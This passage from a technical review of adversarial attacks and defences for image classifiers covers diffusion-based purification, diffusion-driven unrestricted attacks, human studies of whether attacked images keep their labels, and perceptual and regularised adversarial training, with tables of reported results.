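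The perturbations made for a ResNet-50 were mainly high-frequency, while those made for two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B, were mainly at middle and low frequencies. A defence that removed only fine detail should therefore have failed on the transformers. Amerehi and Healy purified the images at t* = 0.15 and measured accuracy on three random sets of 512 images.

| Network and attack | Attacked | Attacked, then purified | Unattacked, then purified |
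| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, pixels | 1.2% | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50, phases | 12.7% | 67.0% | 70.1% |
| ViT-B, pixels | 0.2% | 74.5% | 76.0% |
| ViT-B, phases | 1.9% | 75.0% | 75.9% |
| Swin-B, pixels | 0.1% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| Swin-B, phases | 0.0% | 77.4% | 78.8% |

Purification restored almost all the accuracy it could have, most completely on the transformers, where the perturbations were coarser. So low frequency alone doesn't protect an attack from a diffusion model.

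Amerehi and Healy do not seem to have designed these attacks to account for the purifier. The loss they optimised contains the classifier but not the purifier, and they report accuracy on the same attacked images before and after purification. There is a little doubt about this because one line in their set-up description mentions a tool for computing gradients through the diffusion process.

The 64.3% accuracy that Amerehi and Healy found also suggests that the attacks targeted the classifier alone. It is close to the 67.0% that Nie and colleagues found when they attacked only a ResNet-50 and purified the images afterwards. When their attack included the purifier, accuracy fell to 40.9%. The comparison is only approximate because Nie and colleagues used a different attack, with a limit of 4/255.

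The perturbations were also so small that Amerehi and Healy had to magnify them 20 times to display them. A slight shift in the phases of many waves doesn't add a recognisable object or change the car's colour. Their study therefore tests whether purification can remove faint perturbations at any frequency, and it largely can when the attacker hasn't prepared for purification.

Purification can restore accuracy without removing the whole perturbation. A broad change may survive denoising but stop working because it depended on fine details that the diffusion model has redrawn. The amount of noise mattered little for ViT-B, where accuracy stayed at 74% to 75% for every t* from 0.1 to 0.15. This suggests that the attacks on that network were fragile.

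### Edits made in a diffusion model's own code

An attacker can also use a generative model to keep the altered picture looking natural. *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents the Adversarial Content Attack (ACA), which does this with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text.

1. A captioning model describes the photograph in words.
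2. The attacker runs Stable Diffusion backwards to find the noise from which it would draw this photograph, and fine-tunes one of its text inputs until the redrawn picture matches the original.
3. The attacker changes the noise in ten small steps, each of which raises the classifier's error and keeps the new picture fairly close to the old one.
4. Stable Diffusion draws the final picture from the altered noise.

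The attack can change each number in the noise by at most 0.1, but it sets no limit on how much the pixels change. It may give a hot-air balloon a new texture and a different sky, or slightly change the shape of a strawberry. Computing the exact gradient through all 50 drawing steps would take too much memory, so Chen and colleagues replace the effect of those steps with a constant.

They built the attack on a vision transformer and tested it on an adversarially trained convolutional network, with and without a defence in front of it. The table gives the share of images the network misclassified. The "redrawn" images went through Stable Diffusion without an attack.

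| Images | No input defence | JPEG | DiffPure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 6.8% | 6.2% | 15.4% |
| Redrawn | 6.8% | 7.1% | 16.1% |
| Texture attack (tAdv) | 17.7% | 17.8% | 21.2% |
| Hue and saturation | 25.7% | 25.7% | 39.8% |
| ColorFool | 17.8% | 18.0% | 33.8% |
| Natural Color Fool | 27.4% | 26.8% | 39.6% |
| ACA | 59.8% | 59.7% | 63.7% |

JPEG made almost no difference to any of the attacks in the table. DiffPure raised the errors in every row, but part of that increase isn't due to the attacks, since DiffPure also more than doubled the errors on unmodified images. Subtracting each column's errors on unmodified images from its errors under attack gives a rough measure of the harm due to the attack. By that measure, DiffPure nearly halved the harm from the texture attack, from 10.9 points to 5.8, and slightly reduced the harm from ACA, from 53.0 to 48.3. It increased the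 harm from all three colour attacks, with ColorFool's rising from 11.0 to 18.4. This fits what Nie and colleagues admit about colour.

Chen and colleagues suggest that DiffPure makes attacks easier by lowering the classifier's confidence in the right answer. The attacks were not adapted to DiffPure, so adaptation can't explain their success. The comparison doesn't include ordinary gradient noise, so it doesn't show how much better DiffPure does in the same set-up when the assumption that adversarial images look unnatural holds.

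ACA's images also score well on automatic measures of image quality, averaging 5.54 on NIMA, compared with 5.15 for the unmodified photographs. Such measures partly reward attractive pictures, as Chen and colleagues note, so a heavily retouched photograph can score highly. Fazlija and colleagues found that people are harder to satisfy, but a purifier has to rely on what its own model assigns low probability, so it can't use the cues that made people suspicious unless the model has learned them too.

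### Keeping the subject the same

ACA sometimes changes the subject of the picture, which Chen and colleagues attribute to captions that describe the photograph poorly. *SCA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a serious flaw. In one of its examples, the original shows a woman sitting in a sled with a man beside her, and the person in the sled is missing from the attacked version.

Their own attack ties the new picture more closely to the old one. ACA stores the photograph mainly in the noise from which the drawing starts. SCA also records a separate noise map for every later step:

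z_t = (x_{t−1} − μ_t)/σ_t

Here μ_t is the picture that the model predicts for the next step, x_{t−1} is the one needed to reproduce the photograph, and σ_t is the usual strength of the noise at that step. The map records the difference between the two pictures, scaled by σ_t. The attacker changes only the starting noise and reuses all the recorded maps, which keep steering the generated image back towards the photograph. A multimodal language model supplies a more detailed caption.

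Pan and colleagues report success rates comparable to the best earlier attacks and a twelvefold increase in speed. If these results hold, this kind of attack can succeed without large changes of subject.

Other attacks need no original photograph. AdvDiffuser, which Amerehi and Healy list among the attacks that use generative models, also synthesises natural-looking adversarial examples with a diffusion model. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a sentence, such as a request for a realistic image of a boat, specifically a canoe. The diffusion model generates a matching image, and the attacker steers the generation so that a classifier misclassifies the result.

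Steering is difficult because later denoising steps can remove changes made in earlier ones, just as purification does. At each step, Hu and colleagues therefore use at most four larger steps to produce a rough version of the finished picture, and choose the change that will do the most damage there. With a vision transformer as the source network, this raised the average success rate on a set of networks from 43.3% to 60.1%. In effect, the attack selects changes that survive denoising, although it does so with the attacker's diffusion model, not the defender's.

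### Success that may come from a change of meaning

Without an original photograph, it is harder to tell whether the attacked picture still shows what it should. Hu and colleagues therefore generate two pictures from each sentence. Both share the first quarter of the generation process, then the researchers attack only one and limit how much the two can differ. An attack counts only if the classifier labels the unattacked picture correctly. In a stricter version of the test, the wrong label must also fall outside the correct label's broader category, so calling a great white shark a tiger shark doesn't count.

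They then applied JPEG compression and DiffPure to the attacked images. DiffPure noticeably reduced the success of an ordinary gradient attack, as expected. In most cases it also reduced the success of their own attack, but only slightly. After JPEG compression, their attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time on the network it was designed for.

Two other diffusion-based attacks, AdvDiff and SD-NAE, succeeded more often after purification than before. AdvDiff's success rate was low to begin with, averaging only 4.9% in one of the undefended tests. SD-NAE alters the model's internal version of the sentence, and Hu and colleagues warn that its high success rate may come from real changes in what the picture shows.

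Their similarity scores support the warning. In a typical test, SD-NAE's attacked pictures scored 0.43 for similarity to their unattacked versions, where 1 is a perfect match, and those from Hu and colleagues' attack scored 0.96. If a picture meant to show a goldfinch no longer shows one, the classifier is right not to label it a goldfinch, and the purifier has no error to correct. The results for Hu and colleagues' own attack, which show purification helping a little, are therefore more informative about purification than the more dramatic ones for SD-NAE.

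### Attacks that include the purifier

The colour changes and content edits got past the purifier even though they were made without any knowledge of it. An attacker who designs the attack around the purifier can also succeed with small, noise-like perturbations, but this is laborious with DiffPure because the attacker has to follow the gradient back through every denoising step. Storing all the intermediate results would take too much memory, so Nie and colleagues recompute them by solving a second equation, which keeps memory use constant but introduces small numerical errors. The purifier also draws new noise on each run, so they average the gradient over 20 runs.

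DiffPure's apparent robustness depends heavily on these choices. The table shows the results of four attacks on the same network, all on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255 and t* = 0.1. Accuracy on unmodified images was 89.0%.

| Attack | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Built on the classifier alone, then purified | 89.6% |
| Repeated guesses without gradients | 85.4% |
| Gradients that treat the purifier as if it did nothing | 81.4% |
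| Gradients computed through the purifier | 70.6% |

The purifier's measured robustness falls with each better-informed attack, although the purifier seems to solve the problem completely when tested only against the first attack. Even the last attack may not find the true minimum.

Randomness accounts for much of the remaining protection. When Nie and colleagues removed the fresh noise from the reverse steps, accuracy under attack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%, while accuracy on unmodified images rose slightly. They compare the benefit to that of randomised smoothing. The experiment doesn't show whether randomness protects the classifier or only makes the gradient harder to estimate, as it did in several of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke.

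In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) re-examined how researchers test these defences and concluded that earlier evaluations had overstated their robustness. Their criticism concerns ordinary perturbations inside a norm ball, so it doesn't show that diffusion models preserve natural-looking edits. Nor is ACA's success evidence that DiffPure's gradients were wrong.

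### Purifiers since DiffPure

DiffPure's other acknowledged weakness was that it was slow. Classifying an ImageNet photograph on one graphics processor took 0.06 seconds without purification and 17 seconds with it at t* = 0.15. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) identifies the many denoising steps as the main obstacle to practical use and proposes a faster purifier. Faster purification would also mean adaptive testing took less computation, since the attacker must run the same steps many times for each image.

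Several newer designs are meant to remove more of the attack without losing the content. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) uses the input image to guide the reverse process and repeats the cycle, so a perturbation that survives one round may disappear in the next. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a related method that runs the full reverse process and uses the attacked image only as guidance.

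Repeating purification should help most with perturbations that each round weakens. If a recoloured car still looks plausible after the first round, a second round is unlikely to restore its original colour.

Amerehi and Healy review other variants. One denoises the image several times with different random seeds and takes a majority vote over the classifier's predictions. Another fine-tunes the purifier on adversarial examples, so it loses some of the independence from particular attacks that made purification attractive. Lee and Kim use a schedule that gradually changes the amount of noise between rounds.

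AMRM-Pure (Dou et al., 2026) continues in the same direction. It depends on the attack distorting the relations between image patches, but those relations may be ordinary in an image that a diffusion model has redrawn as a whole.

DiffPure remains a common benchmark. It did better than JPEG in the 2026 tests on vision-language models, but those attackers needed to produce one particular wrong description, while ACA succeeds with any wrong answer.

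## When a changed image still deserves its old label

SD-NAE's images may have fooled classifiers because the images no longer showed what the prompt described. The same could be true of any blended, recoloured or redrawn image, so someone has to check whether people would still give it the old label.

### A second picture from 5% to 50%

Suppose an attacker mixes the frog into the photograph of the red car and raises the frog's share step by step. The table gives likely answers from someone asked to name the main object.

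| Frog's share | A person's likely answer | What a good classifier should do | Is "frog" an error? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | Car | Answer "car" | Yes |
| 10% | Car, with a faint pattern on it | Answer "car" | Yes |
| 25% | Car, with a frog showing through | Put "car" first and "frog" second | Yes, as the only label |
| 50% | Car, frog or both, depending on the photographs | Give both labels or decline | No |

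These answers are estimates, but some evidence exists for blends of 10% and above. Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, showed 81 people blends of two CIFAR-10 images, told them the two categories, and asked how much of each the blend contained. The median answers followed a rough S-shaped curve, changing fastest around the middle. Average confidence fell from 0.79 when one image made up 90% of the blend to 0.63 when the shares were equal.

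What people see in a blend depends heavily on the photographs. On average, people judged one even blend of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird, and a blend of 25% dog and 75% aeroplane to be 42% dog. *Perceptual Dominance in Brief Presentations of Mixed Images* (Gruber, Haruvi and colleagues, 2018) found that people who briefly see a mixture of two images tend to perceive only one of them, and that networks behave similarly. An attacker who picks a dominant second photograph may therefore change what people see well before that photograph makes up half of the blend.

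A 50% blend of the car and frog photographs has the same pixels whichever one the attacker started from, so the starting photograph can't determine its true label. If it did, the same image would be a car in one test and a frog in another, and a classifier that gives each image one label would have to fail one of them.

Giving an image two labels also makes the probabilities ambiguous. A 0.8 for "car" and 0.2 for "frog" could describe a picture that clearly contains both, or a picture of one object that the classifier can't quite identify. Collins and colleagues found that this distinction matters in training. Compared with networks trained on mixup's own labels, networks did worse when trained on people's average estimates of the mixture, but better when the labels also reflected how unsure people were.

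### Hybrid images, face morphs and recoloured fruit

A hybrid image combines the low spatial frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of another. *Hybrid images* (Oliva, Torralba and Schyns, 2006) includes an example in which people look sad up close but their expressions change when the viewer steps back a few metres.

The effect depends on how large the picture appears. At half a metre, a picture 20 centimetres wide spans about 23 degrees, so detail at 56 cycles across the picture has about 2.5 cycles per degree, which people see very well. At 5 metres the same detail has about 24 cycles per degree, and people need far more contrast to see it. Broad shapes at 7 cycles across go from 0.3 to 3 cycles per degree over the same change in distance, so they become easier to see.

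When an image combines the fine detail of one object with the coarse shapes of another, a person would name one object up close and the other from across the room, and both answers would be right. A good classifier should give both labels, or one label for a stated viewing distance. It could detect the conflict by classifying the image twice, once at full size and once after shrinking, which removes fine detail much as stepping back does. Attacks that swap frequency bands, such as F-mixup, make images like this, so whether some of their successes count as classifier errors may depend on the viewing distance.

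A face morph lines up the features of two people and averages their shapes and colours, so it looks like one ordinary face. Friends of either person might recognise their friend in it. A system that checks passports should reject the morph or ask for a new photograph, because if it accepted both labels, two people could travel on one document.

This is hard to do with a simple similarity threshold. Suppose a network represents each face as a vector of length 1 and compares faces by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. If two people's vectors have a cosine of c and the morph's vector lies exactly halfway between them, its cosine with each is

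√((1 + c)/2)

For unrelated people with c = 0, this score is 0.71. A system that accepts any score above 0.5 would match the morph to both people. A threshold above 0.71 would stop it, but would also reject pairs of photographs of the same person that score lower because of age or lighting.

Colour rarely affects whether something is a car, but it can determine which fruit something is. If an attacker turns a lemon green, many people will call it a lime. A classifier with classes for both fruits should answer "lime", or give both labels if the shape still suggests a lemon. If it has no lime class, it should give no label.

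Whether the old label still applies also depends on how finely the label list divides objects. ImageNet has a category for Granny Smith apples, which are green. If an attacker turns one red, people will still call it an apple, but probably not a Granny Smith. A classifier that could answer "apple" would be right whether the fruit was green or red. Training on random colour shifts, which helped Hosseini and Poovendran's network, could be harmful here because it could teach a classifier to ignore the colours that distinguish one fruit from another.

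### Defining and testing unrestricted attacks

Fazlija and colleagues wrote a formal definition of an unrestricted adversarial example for SCOOTER, their framework for testing such images on people. It starts with an image x that has exactly one correct label, which the model f gives. The attacker turns x into x′ by some transformation that isn't defined by a limit on pixel distance. The new image is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

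1. People's most common label is the same for x′ as for x.
2. The model's answer f(x′) differs from that label.
3. People's average ratings of how real x and x′ look differ by no more than a tolerance Δ.

The first condition can hold even when people barely agree on the new label. If 99 out of 100 people call the original a car, and 51 call the new version a car while 49 call it a frog, the most common label hasn't changed. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with a stricter rule. Attackers could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle, but it counted only if every human judge agreed on which of the two it clearly showed. Models could abstain on any submission, as long as they answered correctly on at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures. Under these rules, an even blend of the two can't count against a classifier.

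The third condition concerns whether people notice the edit, which is separate from what they think the picture shows. For example, people can tell that a picture of a bright green dog has been edited and still recognise the dog.

Fazlija and colleagues tested the third condition on six attacks. Participants had to pass a colour-vision test, spot the edited picture in at least five of six pairs, and pass attention checks. The 346 who did so each rated 50 unmodified ImageNet photographs and 50 attacked images, on a scale from −2 for "definitely modified" to +2 for "definitely real". The attacks targeted a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with a perturbation limit of 4/255. In the table, cAdv is the colour attack by Bhattad and colleagues, and the last three attacks use diffusion models.

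| Attack | Participants | Success against the network | Rating of attacked images | Rating of real photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hue and saturation | 74 | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | 61 | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | 61 | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | 50 | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | 50 | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | 50 | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

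Fazlija and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.2 because average ratings of real photographs varied by about that much between groups of 50 people. Even AdvPP, the least noticeable attack, had a gap of 1.11, so none of the six attacks meets the third condition on average.

An average rating doesn't show how often people noticed an edit, but GPT-4o's ratings on the same scale give a rough idea of how often a viewer might. GPT-4o marked 89% to 95% of the images from DiffAttack and the three colour attacks as modified, 61% of those from ACA and 29% of those from AdvPP. It classified 96% of the unmodified photographs as real.

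Participants never had to name the object, so the study did not measure how often they disagreed with the original label. To start from clear labels, the researchers took ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs and removed those with no object from the list and those with several, such as a starfish beside a sea anemone, which left 39,394. In the removed fifth, an attack could appear to succeed because the model switched from one correct label to another, or because the given label had never been correct.

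A changed image can be hard to recognise even when the original was clear. Fazlija and colleagues describe ACA's outputs as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals and usually show the main object in an abstract way. Some of ACA's successes might no longer count if people had to name what they saw.

### What doubtful labels do to success rates

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images within the usual norm ball of radius 8/255. Their network, the most robust at the time, misclassified 2,629 of them. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then tried to name the objects in those images. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence.

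Of the 2,629 images, 727 failed this test. In 39% of the failures, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Removing the invalid images raised the network's accuracy from 73.71% to

7,371 / (10,000 − 727) = 79.49%

and so lowered the attack's success rate from 26.3% to 20.5%.

The exact numbers are uncertain because the only raters were three people who worked on the project. CIFAR-10 images are also so small that people mislabel some of them without any attack. But the raters' accuracy was about 25 points lower on attacked images than on clean ones, so the attack did change what they saw.

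The problem grows as classifiers improve. Suppose that 7.3% of attacked images no longer deserve their original label, whichever network is attacked, and that every network is marked wrong on all of them. These images would make up about 15% of the errors of a network with a 50% error rate, and 73% of the errors of one with a 10% error rate. A perfect classifier would still have a measured error rate of 7.3%.

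The correction may also be incomplete, because Bartoldson and colleagues asked people only about images that the network got wrong. Some of the 7,371 images counted as correct may also no longer fit their original label, and the network's answers on those would be wrong.

### When the meaning changes but the answer stays the same

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues call images that cause this mistake "invariance-based adversarial examples". To find such images, they built a classifier that can run backwards. Its final layer holds the scores for ImageNet's 1,000 categories and, separately, all the remaining information about the picture. They combined the scores from one photograph with the remaining information from another, then ran the classifier backwards to get an image.

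The new images looked like the second photograph but received exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. A gradient search produced similar failures in an ordinary ResNet-152. Jacobsen and colleagues partly blame the standard training loss, which does not push a network to use every feature that matters to a category once a few predict the label well.

These images are also ordinary adversarial examples relative to the second photograph, since they look like it but get a different label. Without a limit on the size of the change, the two errors differ only in which image you start from. They become distinct when the attacker must stay close to one original.

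Training a network to ignore small changes can make the second error more likely. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes an extreme case in which a classifier gives the same answer to every image. No perturbation can change its answer, so it is perfectly robust in the usual sense but useless. A more realistic example is a digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. It resists most small changes, but rounding can make an image that people read as a 1 identical to one they read as a 4.

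Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested whether limited changes to MNIST digits would alter the labels people gave them. For each image, they searched for the closest match among slightly rotated or shifted training images of other digits. They then changed the original towards that match within a fixed limit. Forty people labelled the changed images, mixed with unmodified digits, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

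The automated attack changed people's answer for 21% of the digits with an L-infinity limit of 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1), and for 37% with a limit of 0.4. When one of the researchers edited digits by hand, the figure at 0.4 rose to 88%. The next table shows how often four networks gave the new label on the images where the automated attack had succeeded. ABS compares an image with generative models of the ten digits, and Binary-ABS first rounds the pixels to black or white.

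| Network | Limit 0.3 | Limit 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training, limit 0.3 | 0% | 16% |
| ABS | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 0% | 8% |

The ordinary network did best at both limits. The figures for 0.3 come from only about 20 images, but a further experiment supports them. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with L-infinity limits from 0 to 0.4, and those with larger limits agreed with people less often.

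The researchers also tested a network whose designers had proved that it would keep the original label on at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The proof is correct, but it also covers changes that lead people to label the digit differently.

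A limit of 0.4 lets each pixel change by up to 102 of 255 levels, far more than the usual limits for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task where networks had become robust to such large changes, and they expect the problem to appear on other tasks as robustness improves. The 727 invalid CIFAR-10 images suggest that an image's correct label can change within a limit of 8 levels, but they don't show that robust networks wrongly keep the old label at that limit.

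### Why a wider norm ball is not enough

Training with a limit large enough to cover semantic and blended attacks can require a network to keep the old label after the object has changed. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, and the new image was at an L2 distance of only 19 from the original. Random noise of the same length leaves the goldfinch easy to recognise. The 20% blend calculated earlier was about 27 from its original. For photographs of similar size, an L2 ball wide enough to include that blend would also include the pineapple, and a network robust throughout the ball would have to call the pineapple a goldfinch.

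The pineapple has a different label from the original image but is closer to it in L2 distance than the blend, which has the same label. No choice of radius can therefore make the ball exclude the pineapple and include the blend.

Changing the norm can't fully solve this either. If some distance always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, a program with one labelled example per category could label every image correctly by copying the label of the nearest example. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. An imperfect distance could still be more useful than L2, and a defender can also combine a norm ball with other kinds of change. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to adversarial training, their networks agreed with people more often, although those trained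 with large limits still did worse than an undefended network.

### Failures that ambiguity cannot explain

Many semantic attacks leave no reasonable doubt about the correct label. None of CIFAR-10's ten categories, which include cars, ships, cats and horses, depends on colour, so a horse turned green is still a horse. Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shifts still made networks misclassify most of the dataset's images, although some of those tiny images may have become hard to recognise.

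On the expanded ImageNet-UA benchmark, an ordinary network got almost every attacked image wrong, while people got at most about a fifth wrong under any one attack. Even if every human mistake reflected a real change of label, such changes would explain at most about a fifth of the network's failures. In the CIFAR-10 study by Bartoldson and colleagues, 1,902 of the 2,629 apparent errors, or 72%, remained errors after the naming test.

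Ambiguity matters most when categories are narrow or the attacker can redraw the object. Colour helps people tell a goldfinch from other small birds, so recolouring one may change its correct label on ImageNet, though its label on CIFAR-10 would still be "bird". For such attacks, researchers could show people the original and attacked images separately, ask them to choose from the classifier's list of labels, and count only the attacked images that people give the same label as the original.

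## Defences built for a wider range of changes

An L2 ball wide enough for the 20% blend also contains the pineapple that replaced the goldfinch, so a defence against a wider range of changes needs another way to define them. Researchers have tried learned distances, limits on how far a network's features can move, training on images made by generative models, and using generative models as classifiers. Most of these defences do better than ordinary adversarial training against at least some attacks not used in training, though usually with some loss of accuracy on unmodified images.

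### Perceptual adversarial training

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi keep the two-part optimisation of Mądry and colleagues but replace the norm ball with a distance called LPIPS:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

To compute φ(x), the defence runs the image x through a convolutional network and rescales the activations at each position to have length 1 across channels. It then divides each layer's activations by the square root of that layer's number of positions and joins all the layers into one vector. During training, the attacker can use any image x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, however much its pixels differ from those of x.

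In a test of whether LPIPS distance matches human perception, people saw an original and an attacked image for one second each and said whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. Equally visible attacks also had similar LPIPS distances, while their L2 and L-infinity distances varied widely. A single LPIPS limit can therefore cover several kinds of attack that would need very different L2 or L-infinity limits.

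The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-100, which has a tenth of ImageNet's categories. Perceptual training used none of the first five attacks. The sixth, LPA, searches for the most damaging image within an LPIPS limit.

| Test images | Ordinary | L-infinity training | L2 training | Perceptual training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 89.1% | 81.7% | 75.3% | 72.6% |
| L-infinity | 0.0% | 55.7% | 46.1% | 45.0% |
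| L2 | 0.0% | 3.7% | 41.0% | 37.7% |
| JPEG attack | 0.0% | 10.8% | 56.6% | 53.0% |
| StAdv (moves pixels) | 0.0% | 4.6% | 22.8% | 51.3% |
| ReColorAdv (recolours) | 2.4% | 37.5% | 31.2% | 45.1% |
| Worst of these five | 0.0% | 0.5% | 12.3% | 32.5% |
| LPA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.4% |

Perceptual training did much better than L2 training against moved pixels and recolouring, but slightly worse against the other three held-out attacks. Its accuracy on unmodified images was only 2.7 points lower than that of L2 training, but 16.5 points lower than that of ordinary training.

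The last row is the most worrying. Laidlaw and colleagues trained the network on a faster, less thorough version of LPA, so LPA is the attack closest to its training, yet the full version still caused errors on almost every image.

Perceptual training no longer assumes that one pixel distance can describe every attack, but it still assumes that the harmful change is hard to see. Turning a red car green is an obvious change, so the defence is not meant to cover it.

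### Limiting how far features move

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, give a formal account of when robustness carries over. Let S be the changes used in training and T the changes available to the attacker. They call the attacker unforeseen if T contains everything in S and more. For a feature extractor h, they define the variation over a set of changes N as

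V(h, N) = average over images of ( max ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ )

where x₁ and x₂ are any two versions of the same image that N allows. They prove that the worst-case loss over T exceeds the worst-case loss over S by at most a constant times V(h, T).

The defender doesn't know T, so they can only train to reduce V(h, S) and hope that V(h, T) falls too. With linear features, doubling the width of an L-infinity ball doubles the variation. A ball wide enough to turn the red car green has about 21 times the variation of the usual 8-level ball, so the guarantee would be very weak. For real networks, Dai and colleagues measured how V(h, T) changed with V(h, S) for L-infinity and L2 balls and found that a straight line with a fairly shallow slope bounded it. They did not prove that such a line exists in general, and they warn that their bounds can be loose.

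Their defence, variation regularisation, adds the variation over S to the adversarial training loss. The table shows accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In the last two columns, an image counts as correct only if the network also withstands the training attack. "All attacks" adds attacks with larger L-infinity and L2 limits, StAdv and recolouring.

| Training | Unmodified | Training attack | StAdv | All attacks |
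| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L2, limit 0.5 | 88.5% | 66.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| The same, with regularisation | 85.2% | 67.4% | 34.4% | 11.8% |
| L-infinity, limit 8/255 | 82.8% | 47.5% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| The same, with regularisation | 72.9% | 48.8% | 18.6% | 12.6% |

The L2 network became much more accurate against StAdv but lost about three points of accuracy on unmodified images. The L-infinity network improved less against StAdv and lost ten points on unmodified images.

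Recolouring was a weak test of these networks. For every CIFAR-10 network trained with an L-infinity limit, adding the recolouring attack to the training attack left accuracy exactly the same, so recolouring never fooled a network on an image where noise had failed. The random hue and saturation shifts of Hosseini and Poovendran would have been a much harder test.

Regularisation also helps with the weakness in perceptual training. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with an LPIPS limit of 1 had only 9.8% accuracy against LPA, even though the attack was restricted to half that limit. Adding regularisation raised this to 30.8% and increased accuracy on unmodified images from 71.6% to 72.5%.

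Variation regularisation allows for attackers who make changes outside the set used in training, but it still assumes that features which are stable over that set stay fairly stable beyond it.

### Worst-case changes to learned factors

AdvMix, which Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, introduced, has no limit on pixel change at all. It uses StyleGAN, a generator that builds a face from a list of numbers. The coarse numbers control features such as pose, and the fine ones mainly control the colour scheme. A training image is then

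new image = generator(coarse factors of A, fine factors of B)

with the label of A. The researchers first find the factors that reproduce photograph A. They then use the classifier's gradient to search for the fine factors most likely to cause an error.

On unattacked photographs of celebrities, AdvMix raised accuracy at detecting smiles from 90.2% to 92.3%, which removes about a fifth of the errors, and raised accuracy on three other attributes by one to two points. Adversarial training with a limit of 8/255 lowered accuracy on all four. AdvMix is therefore a counterexample to the idea that robustness always lowers clean accuracy. But Gowal and colleagues did not report accuracy under any held-out attack.

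Searching for the worst case matters most when the generator rarely produces the difficult images. In an experiment with coloured digits, 99.9% of the digits in the generator's training set were red. A simple classifier reached 53.6% accuracy when it trained on random changes and 85.0% with AdvMix. When the generator's training set was balanced, random changes did slightly better, at 88.6% against 85.1% for AdvMix.

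AdvMix assumes that the fine factors never affect the label. This is reasonable for detecting smiles, but a classifier that identifies hair colour or separates lemons from limes would learn to ignore the colour it needs. AdvMix also covers only images that its generator can produce, and a generator of faces is unlikely to produce a face with a faint image of a frog blended over the forehead.

### Training on images from AdvDiffuser

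A defender can also train on the output of a diffusion-based attack. *AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues) trained one CIFAR-10 network on altered versions of real photographs and another on images generated from scratch. The table compares both with a network trained against L2 attacks.

| Test images | Altered photographs | Generated from scratch | L2 training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 81.8% | 61.2% | 90.2% |
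| L-infinity, 8/255 | 8.0% | 22.8% | 33.4% |
| L2, 1.0 | 7.8% | 25.4% | 38.6% |
| JPEG attack | 3.0% | 17.6% | 6.4% |
| ReColorAdv | 39.0% | 34.4% | 38.0% |
| LPA | 35.6% | 30.2% | 0.0% |
| StAdv | 1.5% | 6.8% | 0.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that this training gives some robustness to every kind of attack, including those not used in training. They are right, but most of the advantage is against LPA. Across the other three non-norm attacks, the network trained on altered photographs averages 14.5% accuracy and the L2 network 14.9%. The network trained on images generated from scratch averages 19.6%, but it misclassifies almost 40% of unmodified images, compared with 5.3% under ordinary training.

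The LPA result is odd because LPA was the strongest attack on almost every network in the tests by Laidlaw and colleagues, yet here it did far less damage than ordinary L-infinity noise. The new training may help against LPA, or the attack's search may have failed on these networks.

This defence removes the norm-ball limit but still assumes that the attacker's images resemble those from the defender's generator. The table doesn't include AdvDiffuser's own images, so it can't show how well the training works when that assumption holds.

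### Classifying with a model of each class

For each label y, a generative classifier estimates how probable the image x would be if y were its label, whereas an ordinary classifier estimates how probable y is given x. The generative classifier then chooses the label with the highest value. If all labels are equally common, this is the same as choosing the most probable label for the image, by Bayes' theorem.

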